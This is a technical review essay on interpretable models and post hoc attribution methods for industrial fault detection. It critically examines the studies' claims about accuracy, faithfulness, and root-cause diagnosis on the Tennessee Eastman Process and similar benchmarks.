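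Such features help trees too. A pump's efficiency is proportional to flow times pressure rise, divided by motor power. A tree given the raw readings has to approximate this relation with many small steps, but a single limit on the computed efficiency can catch a worn pump.

The drawback is that a feature discards everything its designer didn't think to keep. Poor lubrication, for example, may produce no clear peak at either bearing frequency, but a network trained on the full signal could learn to recognise it, given enough examples. No detector that uses only the two computed numbers can outperform the best possible detector that uses the whole signal. With limited data, however, a detector that uses the two numbers may well outperform a whole-signal detector trained in practice.

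### A "glass box" made of boosted trees

A recent classifier for the Tennessee Eastman Process appears to be both accurate and interpretable. Avanashilingam and Velayudhan, who work for the automation company Yokogawa, call it a "glass-box" framework in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Fault Classification in the Tennessee Eastman Process* (2026). It splits each signal into a slow trend and faster cycles, computes summary statistics over windows of 60 readings (three hours), and trains a separate classifier on each part. It then averages the two classifiers' probabilities.

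Both classifiers are large ensembles of boosted trees built with LightGBM. Their transparency comes from SHAP, a post hoc attribution method. The classifiers themselves are black boxes, so their score can't show whether a model that is interpretable by design would be as accurate.

The gain in accuracy is also smaller than the abstract suggests. The reported average gain of 4.34% covers only the seven classes out of 21 that improved. Across all classes, accuracy rose by 1.37 percentage points, from 93.19% with one LightGBM classifier on the unsplit signals to 94.56%, and the F1 score, averaged over the classes, rose from 0.928 to 0.942. Avanashilingam and Velayudhan kept whole simulation runs apart when they split the data, which is a sound precaution against leakage.

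The published accuracy may also not carry over to live monitoring. The Hodrick–Prescott filter, which separates trend from cycles, normally estimates the trend at each moment partly from later readings, which a live monitor doesn't have yet.

### Sixteen readable methods and no black box

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of readable models, though it is not specific to industry. Billa and colleagues ran sixteen methods on 216 real data sets from a public collection. They tuned every method on every data set, which removes one common source of unfairness. Nine methods predicted a number on 137 of the data sets, and seven chose between two classes on the other 79. Four methods appear in both groups and are counted twice.

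On two-class problems, the closest match to fault detection, the Explainable Boosting Machine did slightly better than the other methods. The others' results overlapped too much to give a stable ranking, except that naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict the best method from features of the data, such as its size and how much the classes overlap, but largely failed, so an engineer would have to try several methods.

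GOSDT produced much smaller trees than the ordinary greedy method, but they were slightly less accurate. This weakens the suggestion that Breiman's choice of algorithm explains much of the accuracy gap between trees and forests. GOSDT also took about 100 times as long to train, but the study capped the final fit at 300 seconds on one processor core, which would matter little to a plant that refits its detector once a month.

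Differences were much clearer when the task was to predict a number, as a monitor does when it estimates one sensor's reading from the others and raises an alarm if the actual reading disagrees. The Explainable Boosting Machine did best, closely followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Plain linear models were near the bottom. Symbolic regression seems well suited to process plants, where a formula such as "pressure drop = constant × flow²" may be literally true. Billa and colleagues excluded simulated data sets, many of which come from exact physical equations, because they might have favoured such methods.

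The study included no random forests, boosted trees or ordinary neural networks, so it can't measure the accuracy gap. Billa and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, which focused on additive models, as strong evidence against the trade-off. An individual plant could measure this gap on its own data by fairly testing an Explainable Boosting Machine against a good black box with the same features.

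### When a readable model costs accuracy

The Rashomon argument depends on conditions that a plant may not meet. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) takes a large Rashomon set as proof that a simple, accurate model exists, but only "under suitable assumptions", mainly that simple models closely approximate the complicated ones. If none do, there may be no simple model as accurate as the best complicated ones, even when there are many of those.

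More data also weakens the case for simplicity. Semenova and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of a model in the Rashomon set exceeds its training error by no more than

(2 ÷ 3*n*) ln(*R* ÷ δ) + √((2σ² ÷ *n*) ln(*R* ÷ δ))

In this formula, *n* is the number of training examples, *R* the number of models in the set, and σ² the largest variance of the loss among them. With a million models, a variance of 0.1 and δ at 5%, the limit is about 10 percentage points for 500 examples and 0.8 for 50,000. A factory with 50,000 reliably labelled joints therefore has much less reason to choose simple models, because overfitting is less likely.

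Interactions among many variables are another obstacle. Suppose a product is faulty whenever an odd number of three valves are open, and all eight combinations are equally common. Knowing the states of any two valves leaves the chance of a fault at 50%, so the best-fitting additive model, even with pair terms, predicts 50% for every combination. A decision tree can classify every combination correctly with eight leaves, but with ten valves it would need 1,024. One rule would be enough if somebody thought to add a feature that records whether the number of open valves is odd. Few real faults are this difficult, but control systems do contain logic that depends on several settings at once.

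Rudin and colleagues accept in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that very small models almost always lose some accuracy, but they deny that interpretable models in general do, because a model can be readable without being tiny. The dispute therefore depends partly on what counts as readable. Rudin leaves that definition to each field, so an advocate can relax it until an accurate model qualifies. A fair test would fix the definition first, for example as a decision tree with at most ten leaves or an additive model with at most eight curves, and then measure the difference in accuracy.

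### Who does the work?

Rudin concedes that readable models can take a lot of work to build. Someone who knows the process has to design the features and decide what a readable model should look like, and many organisations have no analysts trained to do this. Readable models also tend to reveal problems in the data, and fixing these improves the result but delays its use.

Her answer is that, for high-stakes decisions, an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. This is convincing for a reactor where a missed fault could kill someone, but less so for a crimping press, where a false alarm costs little. Rudin and colleagues themselves say that low-stakes decisions don't require interpretable models. The analyst's time also adds up across many machines. If looking up the bearing dimensions and checking the features takes an hour per pump, a site with 1,000 pumps needs about 25 working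 weeks.

Symbolic regression software can take over part of this work by finding the form of an equation without a person proposing it. In tests by Billa and colleagues, the program PySR handled many input variables well because it first selects the useful ones. Its relative performance fell on larger data sets, probably because it is built to favor short formulas and so missed finer patterns.

Language-model agents could considerably reduce the labour of building readable models, since an agent can write the code for a bearing-frequency feature or propose a rule for an engineer to check. But automation also makes black boxes easier to build. Avanashilingam and Velayudhan, for example, chose LightGBM with an in-house system that automates model selection. An agent can't work out from sensor data alone that a technician used the code "bearing" for every noisy pump, or that the maintenance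 crew fitted a different bearing last spring. Someone at the plant has to supply those facts, and a readable model makes it easier to notice when they are missing.

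## Do post hoc explanations describe the detector truly?

Engineers who don't want to spend weeks building a readable model can keep their black box and compute an attribution for each alarm. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented SHAP, now the most widely used attribution method, as a response to the "tension between accuracy and interpretability". If SHAP's attributions are faithful to the model, engineers may no longer have to choose between the two. But faithfulness is hard to judge, partly because the main methods define a sensor's contribution to a decision differently.

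### Shapley values

SHAP builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. In fault detection, the sensors correspond to the people and the detector's score to the payment. Suppose every sensor's input to the detector starts at a normal value, and the actual readings replace these values one at a time, in random order. Each replacement may change the score, and that change is credited to the sensor. A sensor's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

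A detector might measure how far temperature and pressure are above normal and use the smaller number as its score, so the score is high only if both are high. If the temperature is 1 unit above normal and the pressure is 3 units above, the score is 1. If the temperature reading arrives first, the score stays at 0 until the pressure arrives, so the pressure gets all the credit. In the other order, the temperature gets it. The Shapley value averages the credit over both orders, so each sensor gets ½.

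For *n* sensors, the value for sensor *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other sensors, |*S*| is the number of sensors in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the detector's average score given only those sensors' readings. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the sensors in *S* come before *i*. Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of dividing the score has all three properties they consider desirable. One is that the values add up to the difference between the actual score and the average score.

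The uniqueness holds only for a given definition of *v*(*S*). Most detectors can't run with sensors missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from background data, a set of example readings chosen by the user. This choice changes what the attribution measures. If the score is simply the temperature, a reading of 90 °C gets an attribution of 10 against a background averaging 80 °C, but 0 against a background from a hotter operating condition that averages 90 °C.

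The formula is also expensive. The 52 Tennessee Eastman variables form about 4.5 quadrillion sets, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing Shapley values exactly is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that works for every model. In practice, software uses shortcuts:

- Kernel SHAP tries a sample of the sets and estimates the values by weighted linear regression. It works with any model.
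- Deep SHAP passes contributions backwards through a neural network, using approximations at each step.
- Linear SHAP applies to weighted sums. Each sensor's value is its weight times the difference between its reading and its mean.
- Tree SHAP uses the branches of decision trees to compute the values quickly for forests and boosted trees.

### Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation and LIME

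For a neural network, the attribution that requires the least computation is the gradient, the slope of the score with respect to each reading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how it can fail. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as the temperature goes from normal to 1 unit above normal, then stays at 1. At 2 units above normal the slope is zero, so the gradient attributes none of the score to the temperature, even though the score depends only on temperature.

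Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline reading *x′* to the actual reading *x*:

attribution to sensor *i* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) ÷ ∂*xᵢ* dα

Here *F* is the score and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual reading. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives the temperature an attribution of 1. The attributions always add up to the difference between the scores at *x* and at the baseline. Computing them takes 20 to 300 passes through the network.

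Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the detector's score is close to zero. Engineers who have rescaled their sensor readings often use each sensor's mean as the baseline. This is sensible for temperature but odd for raw vibration, because a flat line at the mean would come from a stopped machine.

For the detector that takes the smaller of two numbers, Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to the temperature, because the temperature is the smaller number along the whole line. Shapley values split the credit equally. Both results follow exactly from the methods' rules, and Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one of them "somewhat subjective". Integrated Gradients is more useful here to an engineer who wants to know which reading to bring down, while the equal split reflects that the alarm went off only because both readings were high.

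Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the network's output and works back to its inputs, dividing the relevance of each unit among the units that feed it. In the version that Agarwal and colleagues used on the Tennessee Eastman Process, the amount that unit *u* passes back to unit *l* is

(*xₗwₗᵤ* ÷ (Σ *xw* + ε)) × *Rᵤ*

where *xₗ* is the output of unit *l*, *wₗᵤ* the weight on its connection to *u*, and *Rᵤ* the relevance of *u*. The sum covers all the units that feed *u*. If two units contribute 6 and 2 to a unit with a relevance of 4, they receive 3 and 1. The small number ε prevents division by nearly zero. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs for every possible input can get different attributions from this method, because it depends on how the network is wired.

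LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes a simple local copy of the detector. As Maged and colleagues set out the steps, it:

1. adds random noise to the reading to create many artificial neighbours;
2. records the detector's score for each neighbour;
3. gives each neighbour a weight of exp(−*d*² ÷ σ²), where *d* is its distance from the real reading and σ a width chosen by the user;
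4. fits a simple model, usually a short weighted sum, to those scores and reports its coefficients.

The coefficients can change if a second run draws different neighbours or if σ is changed. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines these sources of uncertainty, which a single bar chart of coefficients doesn't show.

### Two thermometers and three detectors

Suppose two thermometers on a pipe always agree, and both now read 10 degrees above normal. One detector uses the first thermometer's deviation from normal as its score, another uses the second's, and a third uses the average. All three give a score of 10. They have also agreed on every reading in the plant's history, so no test on plant data could tell them apart. Linear SHAP and Integrated Gradients both produce the attributions in this table, which adds a stranger detector that would also match the other three on all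 the plant's data:

| Score (*x*₁ and *x*₂ are the deviations from normal) | First thermometer | Second thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 10 | 0 |
| *x*₂ | 0 | 10 |
| (*x*₁ + *x*₂) ÷ 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2.5*x*₁ − 1.5*x*₂ | 25 | −15 |

Every row is perfectly faithful, and the differences can matter. An engineer responsible for the software would want to know that if the first thermometer's cable breaks, the first detector stops working and the second is unaffected.

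But the pipe is in the same state in every row. A technician who took (10, 0) to mean that the fault was near the first thermometer would be wrong, because those numbers reflect how the detector happened to be trained rather than where the fault is. In the last row, a thermometer that reads 10 degrees too high appears to be evidence against a fault. A better attribution method wouldn't help, because these numbers already describe the detectors correctly.

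Real thermometers never agree perfectly, but strongly correlated sensors are normal in industry. Plants duplicate critical instruments, the flow into a full pipe equals the flow out, and a controller adjusts each valve in response to the quantity it regulates.

SHAP could instead fill in missing readings with the values that the known readings imply when it computes *v*(*S*). If the first thermometer reads 10 degrees high, for example, the second almost certainly does too. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP this way, although their practical approximations mostly assume that inputs are independent. Under this definition, every detector in the table gets (5, 5). These scores reflect how informative each thermometer is about the pipe, but they give the second thermometer half the credit for a decision even when the detector never reads it.

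The independence assumption also leads Kernel SHAP to score combinations of readings that have never occurred. To explain any of these detectors, it would compute the score with one thermometer 10 degrees high and the other normal. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn that when inputs depend on each other, such methods evaluate the model where it had little or no training data. A weighted sum behaves predictably there, but a neural network may return almost anything, and Kernel SHAP includes that output in its average.

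### Deleting what the attribution marks as important

Researchers have no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several that are not equivalent. One checks whether the attributions add up to the change in the detector's score. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients pass this test by construction, but it is a weak test because a method that assigned the whole change to a randomly chosen sensor would also pass.

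The most common test is deletion, in which the researcher replaces the readings that have the largest attributions with a neutral value and measures how much the model's output changes. If the attributions are faithful, the output should change a lot, and it should change much less if the researcher instead replaces the readings that have the smallest attributions.

In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran this test on NASA's simulated jet engines. Their models use the last 30 cycles of sensor data to predict how many flight cycles an engine has left, capped at 125. They compared Integrated Gradients, occlusion (which blanks out a small patch of readings and measures the effect) and attention weights (the numbers a transformer network uses to weigh different moments). For each of 40 test engines, they replaced the top-ranked 20% of readings with the mean.

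Deletion moved the prediction by 35.8 cycles for Integrated Gradients, 35.3 for occlusion and 12.6 for attention. Nguyen and colleagues also started from a blank record and restored only the top 20%, which brought the prediction to within about 12 cycles of the original for Integrated Gradients, 11 for occlusion and 39 for attention. They conclude that engineers should not use attention weights to single out a sensor. This follows from the design, because the attention maps cover only time and give every sensor the same value.

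The numbers are weaker evidence about how the methods compare. The attention weights came from a transformer and the other attributions from an LSTM, so some of the difference may come from the networks. The study also reports no comparison with deleting readings at random, which would show how much of the 35 cycles any deletion would cause. *Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage circuit breakers* (2025) makes that comparison for vibration data.

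Occlusion also has an advantage in this test, because both compute their results by setting readings to the mean. When the engines flew under six operating conditions instead of one, occlusion did much better than Integrated Gradients, with 60.8 cycles against 41.5 on one data set and 51.6 against 35.1 on another. Occlusion may be more faithful there, or it may only be better at predicting how the network reacts to strange inputs, since the mean over six conditions may be a state in which no engine ever flies.

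A similar doubt applies to a test on a simulated steel mill. In *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process* (2024), Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues explained the alarms of eight detectors that monitored 42 variables. For each alarm, they replaced 20 randomly chosen variables with baseline values, repeated this 100 times, and checked whether the change in score matched the sum of those variables' attributions. SHAP did best for all eight detectors. LIME did reasonably well on tree-based detectors but poorly on autoencoders, which were the most accurate. But SHAP also works by replacing groups of variables with background values, so the test resembles SHAP's procedure.

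Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter. Their method, *GRAIL*, divides a recording into stretches and computes Shapley-type values for them. To remove a stretch, it generates a realistic substitute instead of inserting a flat line. They scored each method by how well its attributions predicted the model's response to removal, using both realistic and ordinary replacements. FordA contains recordings of engine noise and Wafer contains sensor data from chip making, with 24 recordings tested from each:

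| Method | FordA, realistic | FordA, ordinary | Wafer, realistic | Wafer, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.864 | 0.048 | 0.542 | −0.079 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.043 | 0.405 | 0.090 | 0.152 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.077 | 0.311 | 0.007 | 0.081 |

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. GRAIL scores far higher than the other two methods with realistic replacements, but lowest with ordinary ones. Menadjiev and colleagues warn about this kind of "teaching to the test", so they report both scores. They also argue that GRAIL holds up on real data under the other methods' scoring rule, but their evidence comes from heartbeats, and GRAIL does not hold up on the industrial recordings.

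The value that replaces deleted points can change an explanation's score even when the attributions stay the same. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested five attribution methods on four data sets, including FordA and Wafer. Their score compares deleting the top-ranked points first with deleting the bottom-ranked ones first. It runs from −1 to 1, and a useless ranking gets about 0. Plain gradients often scored zero or less. Occlusion on one Wafer model scored 0.33 when a local average replaced the deleted points and −0.16 when random noise did, so an engineer who tried only one replacement could have judged the method useful or useless depending on which one they chose.

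Averages also hid differences between classes. Occlusion averaged 0.205 on one FordA model, but the published figures imply about 0.41 for one class and almost exactly zero for the other. Baer and colleagues suspect that the model associates the replacement value with one of the classes. If a detector classifies a flat signal as healthy, flattening parts of a healthy recording will never change the classification, however good the attribution is.

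### Retraining, randomising and planted evidence

One way around unnatural inputs is to delete the readings from the training data too and train a new model. Because the new model is trained on data with such gaps, they don't disrupt its predictions. If its accuracy falls sharply, the deleted readings must have been informative. *AnchorMoE* (2026) uses a variant that keeps only the top 20% of time steps and measures the accuracy of a model retrained on those alone.

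This test measures the information in the data, which may have little to do with what the original model used. If the detector that reads only the first thermometer is retrained without it, the new detector will use the second one and do just as well. The first thermometer would then appear unimportant, although the original detector used nothing else. An explanation that wrongly credits the second thermometer would also do well in a test that retrains on only the top-ranked inputs, because that thermometer is enough to train a good detector. If the explanation method deletes different parts of the record for healthy and faulty examples, the retrained detector can also tell them apart by which parts are missing.

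A randomisation check tests whether an attribution depends on the model's trained weights. Adebayo and colleagues, who introduced the check for image models in 2018, replaced those weights with random numbers and computed the attributions again. An attribution that hardly changes can't be showing what the network learned. Passing the check is only weak evidence that an attribution is right, since it can depend on the weights and still be wrong.

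An attribution method that gives the same result for a trained and an untrained fault detector may still be describing both correctly. In the Tennessee Eastman tests, the untrained autoencoder reacted to large deviations much as the trained ones did, so a faithful attribution might point to the same sensor for both.

Real recordings rarely come with a record of which moments drive a prediction, so there is usually nothing to check an attribution against (Baer, 2026). Researchers can instead add a known pattern to artificial noise, train a classifier to recognise it and check whether the attributions mark the stretch containing the pattern. *xaitimesynth* presents free software for this test.

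In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) used planted evidence to check the deletion test. They created eight data sets of 150-step recordings. Each recording contained a level shift, a pulse, a wave or a trend, and the two classes differed only in the pattern's strength or length. They trained two kinds of network, explained 300 test recordings from each data set with three attribution methods, and scored every attribution by deletion and by its overlap with the planted pattern.

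The overlap and deletion scores hardly agreed, with correlations from −0.18 to 0.29 depending on the data set and class. Overlap with the pattern was better for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of the eight data sets, while the deletion score was better for the other class in six. Without planted evidence, researchers usually have only the deletion score.

Overlap with the planted pattern isn't a pure measure of faithfulness either. A network can recognise a level shift from its edges alone, and a faithful attribution would then mark only the edges. Baer and colleagues accept that their overlap score would penalise that attribution. The planted pattern shows where the evidence is, but researchers have to assume that the model uses all of it.

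On real machines, people often check explanations by eye. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) points out that an attribution map for vibration data contains no theoretical value to compare it with, so an expert usually has to look at the map and judge whether it is physically plausible. This favours explanations that match what the expert expected, so if the model relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation will look wrong.

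### Why explanations disagree

When several methods disagree, one precaution is to trust only what they share. *LiteInception* (2026), which presents a fault classifier for light aircraft, lists the five most important sensors according to each of four attribution methods and keeps only those on all four lists. This filters out quirks of a single method. But if the model happened to use the first thermometer, all four methods could correctly agree on it, and their agreement would be no better evidence about the pipe than one method's result.

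Attributions can depend arbitrarily on the training run. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second LSTM on the same engine data with a different random seed, the number that sets its starting weights. The rank correlation between the two networks' attributions was 0.63 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. Adding a little noise to the sensor readings gave a correlation of about 0.98 for every method, including attention. Attributions can therefore look stable under noise and still change a good deal the next time someone updates the model.

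In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no method can avoid this when inputs are strongly correlated. Their theorem concerns rankings of how important each input is to a model overall. They ask for a ranking that is faithful to each model, stable when someone retrains it, and complete, in the sense that it always puts one input above the other. The proof is short:

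1. If two inputs carry the same information, training can produce a good model that relies more on the first and an equally good one that relies more on the second.
2. A faithful ranking puts the first input on top for one model and the second on top for the other.
3. A stable ranking is the same for both models, so it can't be faithful to both unless it declares a tie.
4. A complete ranking doesn't allow ties.

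The paper's central theorem was checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. In the paper's survey of 77 public data sets, 68% had unstable rankings. The size of the distortion depends on the model. Boosted trees tend to keep using whichever of two similar inputs they picked first. In the paper's idealised version of boosting, when the two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the first one picked gets about 5.3 times the importance of the other. In random forests, which train their trees separately, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

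They propose training at least 25 models, averaging the attributions and reporting ties, which they say reduces the chance of a reversed ranking to below 1%. Averaging (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives (5, 5), which fairly reflects that the two thermometers are equally informative. However, (5, 5) doesn't describe either of the detectors whose attributions were averaged, only the third detector in the table, which averages the two readings. A plant that wants stable explanations that also describe its detector could therefore install the average of the 25 models, but it would have to run all of them.

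Other impossibility results don't depend on correlated inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that for flexible models such as neural networks, a broad class of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing how changing an input would affect the output. The temperature score that levels off shows how this can happen. Integrated Gradients correctly attributes the full score of 1 to the temperature, but cooling the machine from 2 units above normal to 1.5 would leave the score at 1.

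### What attributions are still good for

Supporters of attributions can answer several of these objections. Tree SHAP removes the sampling error for forests and boosted trees, so two runs on the same alarm with the same background give the same numbers. These models are among the most common learned detectors for tables of sensor data. Caraker and colleagues say they do not dispute SHAP's arithmetic. But the user still has to choose the background, and retraining can change the attributions.

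Better background data also help. An engineer can compare an alarm with healthy readings from the same operating condition, so that the attribution doesn't mostly describe a change of product. Generated replacements like those in *GRAIL* avoid some impossible combinations of readings, but their quality depends on the generator. When Menadjiev and colleagues tested their generator directly, its uncertainty estimates were poor, particularly on the data where the attributions made with it had scored as most faithful.

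The best remedy for redundant sensors is to explain them as a group. The two thermometers have a combined attribution of 10 in every row of the table, including the one with 25 and −15. If SHAP treats the pair as a single input, it also replaces both readings together, so it never runs the detector on inputs where the thermometers disagree. The engineer no longer learns which thermometer the detector reads, which matters for maintaining the software but not for finding a hot pipe. Someone has to define the groups, and a plant's piping diagram is a reasonable place to start.

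Grouping also helps with raw signals. A damaged bearing knocks at slightly different moments in each recording, so the importance assigned to any single moment means little. *CS-SHAP* (2025) used simulated vibration with known fault components and found that attributions over frequencies did much better than those over time, which did poorly. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) groups neighbouring inputs into patches, which gives a coarser explanation.

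The best-supported use of attributions is finding mistakes in a model. Molnar and colleagues trained boosted trees on 20 inputs of random noise to predict a target that was also noise. A standard importance measure, which shuffles one input at a time and checks whether accuracy on new data falls, correctly showed that none of the inputs was useful. SHAP showed that the model was using them anyway. When a detector has learned a shortcut, its developer needs to see which inputs it is using.

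Agarwal and colleagues used relevance propagation in a similar way, to choose which variables to drop from their network. The threshold was initially 1% of the highest average relevance, and they kept pruning only as long as the retrained network's accuracy on validation data didn't fall. Because they checked each change this way, the attributions only had to be good guesses.

Engineers can check many suspicions about a detector just as directly. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) proposes a test for forecasting models. If an explanation marks an input as having no influence, changing that input while holding the others fixed should leave the forecast unchanged. A similar test works when an explanation marks something as influential. If attributions suggest that a crimping model has learned to recognise a warm press, an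 engineer can slightly lower the whole force curve of a good joint and see whether the model now rejects it. The result is valid even if the attribution that prompted the test was wrong.

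## Do the explanations find the fault?

An attribution can describe exactly why a detector raised an alarm and still lead a maintenance crew to the wrong place. It ranks sensor readings by how much they contributed to the alarm, but the crew is looking for a physical event, such as a stuck valve or a fouled heat exchanger. The highest-ranked sensors may be far from the fault, because it spreads through the plant and the control system reacts to it before anyone looks at the ranking.

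### A steady temperature and a busy valve

Suppose a controller holds a reactor at 120 °C by adjusting the flow of cooling water, which normally arrives at 20 °C and leaves at 40 °C. If the water instead arrives at 25 °C and still leaves at 40 °C, each litre removes only three quarters as much heat, so the controller raises the flow by a third. The reactor temperature barely moves. The only reading that changes much is the cooling-water flow, although the valve that sets it is working properly. An explanation that attributes the alarm entirely to the flow would be faithful to the detector, but it could lead a technician to waste a day replacing the valve.

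The Tennessee Eastman Process includes this fault as disturbance 4, a step change in the temperature at which cooling water enters the reactor. None of the 52 variables measures that temperature. The nearest are the water's outlet temperature, its flow, and the reactor temperature. The plant also has no sensor for the inlet temperature of the condenser's cooling water, the temperatures of the C and D feeds, or the speed of the reaction. Eight of the 20 disturbances are changes in these unmeasured quantities, so even the best attribution for them can only identify a variable near the root cause.

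Hartung and colleagues found that the controllers on their real distillation plant also suppress deviations in the variables they regulate and shift the effects to flows and to the heat supplied at the bottom of the column. Faults therefore often show up first in the control system's actions. A detector's attributions can't point to valve and flow signals it doesn't receive.

Lippi, Johard and Landucci (2026), in *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control*, show how well a control system can hide a serious fault. They added a small test signal to the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant in ten healthy runs and ten runs of each of two disturbances, and recorded how the reactor pressure, the position of the cooling valve and the share of G in the product responded. When the plant lost its A feed (disturbance 6), the pressure and valve responses each stayed within the band that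 covers 95% of healthy behaviour, but a test on all three variables together separated the faulty runs from the healthy ones. The same test found no difference for disturbance 4, because the controller had opened the cooling valve further and the plant otherwise responded as before.

The choice of variables explains part of this. Lippi and colleagues didn't include the plant's flow meter on the A feed. An engineer who looked at that meter would have seen the root cause at once. Masking is worst when the sensor nearest the fault is missing from the data, and on a real plant nobody knows in advance which sensor that will be.

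### Worse than picking sensors at random

Before an explanation can be scored against the fault, someone has to decide which variables it should identify. *ABIGX* (2023), which presents an attribution method of that name, lists the "root variables" for 14 Tennessee Eastman faults, based on descriptions of the plant and on earlier diagnosis papers. The root variables for the loss of the A feed are the measured A flow and the valve that controls it. Those for a sticking valve on the reactor's cooling water are the reactor temperature, the cooling-water flow and the water's outlet temperature.

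The study trained an autoencoder to detect the faults and explained its alarms with five methods. To measure how well the explanations matched the detector, it started from a healthy reading and inserted the faulty values one at a time, highest attribution first. If the ranking is faithful, the alarm score rises quickly and the result is close to 1. To measure how well the explanations matched the fault, it used AUROC, which here is the chance that a root variable gets a higher attribution than a variable not listed as one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

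| Attribution method | Match to the detector | Match to the root variables |
|---|---|---|
| ABIGX | 0.922 | 0.382 |
| ABIGX, one variable at a time | 0.903 | 0.478 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.913 | 0.395 |
| Plain gradient | 0.897 | 0.470 |
| Contribution plot | 0.896 | 0.326 |

Every method matched the detector well but found the root variables slightly less often than random selection would have. *ABIGX* presents these results as a success because its own two versions each ranked first in one column. It also shows a fault, the sticking cooling valve, for which its method did rank the root variables highest. But the average over 14 faults is the best evidence in this literature that an explanation can be faithful to the detector without finding the fault. The methods probably miss the root variables because the autoencoder's error is largest where a fault's effects accumulate, often some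 distance from where the fault began.

*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) partly blames attribution methods that ignore dependencies between sensors and across time. The criticism is fair, but the method that did worst in the table, the contribution plot, doesn't vary any inputs.

Classifiers have a further problem, which *ABIGX* calls fault class smearing. A classifier has to distinguish faults from one another as well as from normal running, so it also uses variables that indicate other faults. Suppose there are 14 faults and each shifts a different variable. *ABIGX* proves that the best linear classifier for a given fault puts a weight of 14/27 on that fault's variable and −1/27 on each of the other 13. If an engineer uses the sizes of the weights as attributions, the 13 healthy variables together get 93% as much as the faulty one.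 These attributions are faithful, because the classifier does use the healthy variables' normal values as evidence against the other faults. Integrated Gradients reduces the problem by multiplying each weight by how far its variable has moved from normal. If the faulty variable has moved five standard deviations, the other 13 together get about 15% as much.

The root causes used to check the explanations are open to dispute. *SCCAM* (2023), which builds attention weights into a classifier so that it ranks the variables itself, gives a single "true root cause" for each of two faults. It names the stripper temperature for disturbance 10, in which the C feed temperature varies, and the reactor temperature for disturbance 11, in which the inlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water varies. The study reports that its classifier identified both, even with very few examples of each fault. But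 the controller is meant to protect the reactor temperature from disturbance 11. The reactor temperature is a reasonable stand-in for the inlet temperature, which the plant doesn't measure, but the cooling-water flow would be too.

### An "exact" diagnosis

Jang, Pilario and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim for explanations on this simulator. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fault Diagnosis of Industrial Processes*, they set out "to break the traditional tradeoff" between accuracy and interpretability. Their detector is an adversarial autoencoder, which is trained to make the values in its bottleneck follow a chosen distribution. They combine two signs of a fault into one index, an unusual position in the bottleneck and a large reconstruction error, which are similar to the *T*² and SPE statistics in a PCA monitor. They then use SHAP to divide the index among the sensors.

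Jang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated stirred tank and on the Tennessee Eastman Process. The faults included catalyst decay, fouled heat-transfer surfaces, feed disturbances, faulty sensors and sticking valves, according to *Breakthrough research shows the potential of Explainable AI for industrial fault diagnosis* (2023), an account by the UP Diliman Department of Chemical Engineering, where one of the researchers works. Jang and colleagues report "exact fault diagnosis" for single and multiple faults, a judgement they made themselves by comparing their results with those of conventional methods. Their earlier conference abstract, *Break the Trade-Off Relationship between Detection and Diagnosis Performance*, indicates what they were looking for. It reports that the SHAP values isolated the faulty variables with less smearing than a reconstruction-based method did.

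When a sensor is faulty, isolating its variable identifies the root cause. No sensor measures catalyst decay, so an attribution can at most show the pattern that the decay leaves in other readings. Jang and colleagues deal with this by clustering the SHAP values into fault maps, in which each kind of fault has a recognisable pattern. That could be useful even if the pattern never includes the root cause, just as a doctor can recognise measles by the rash. But someone must have diagnosed the same fault before, so the method needs the labelled examples that autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary.

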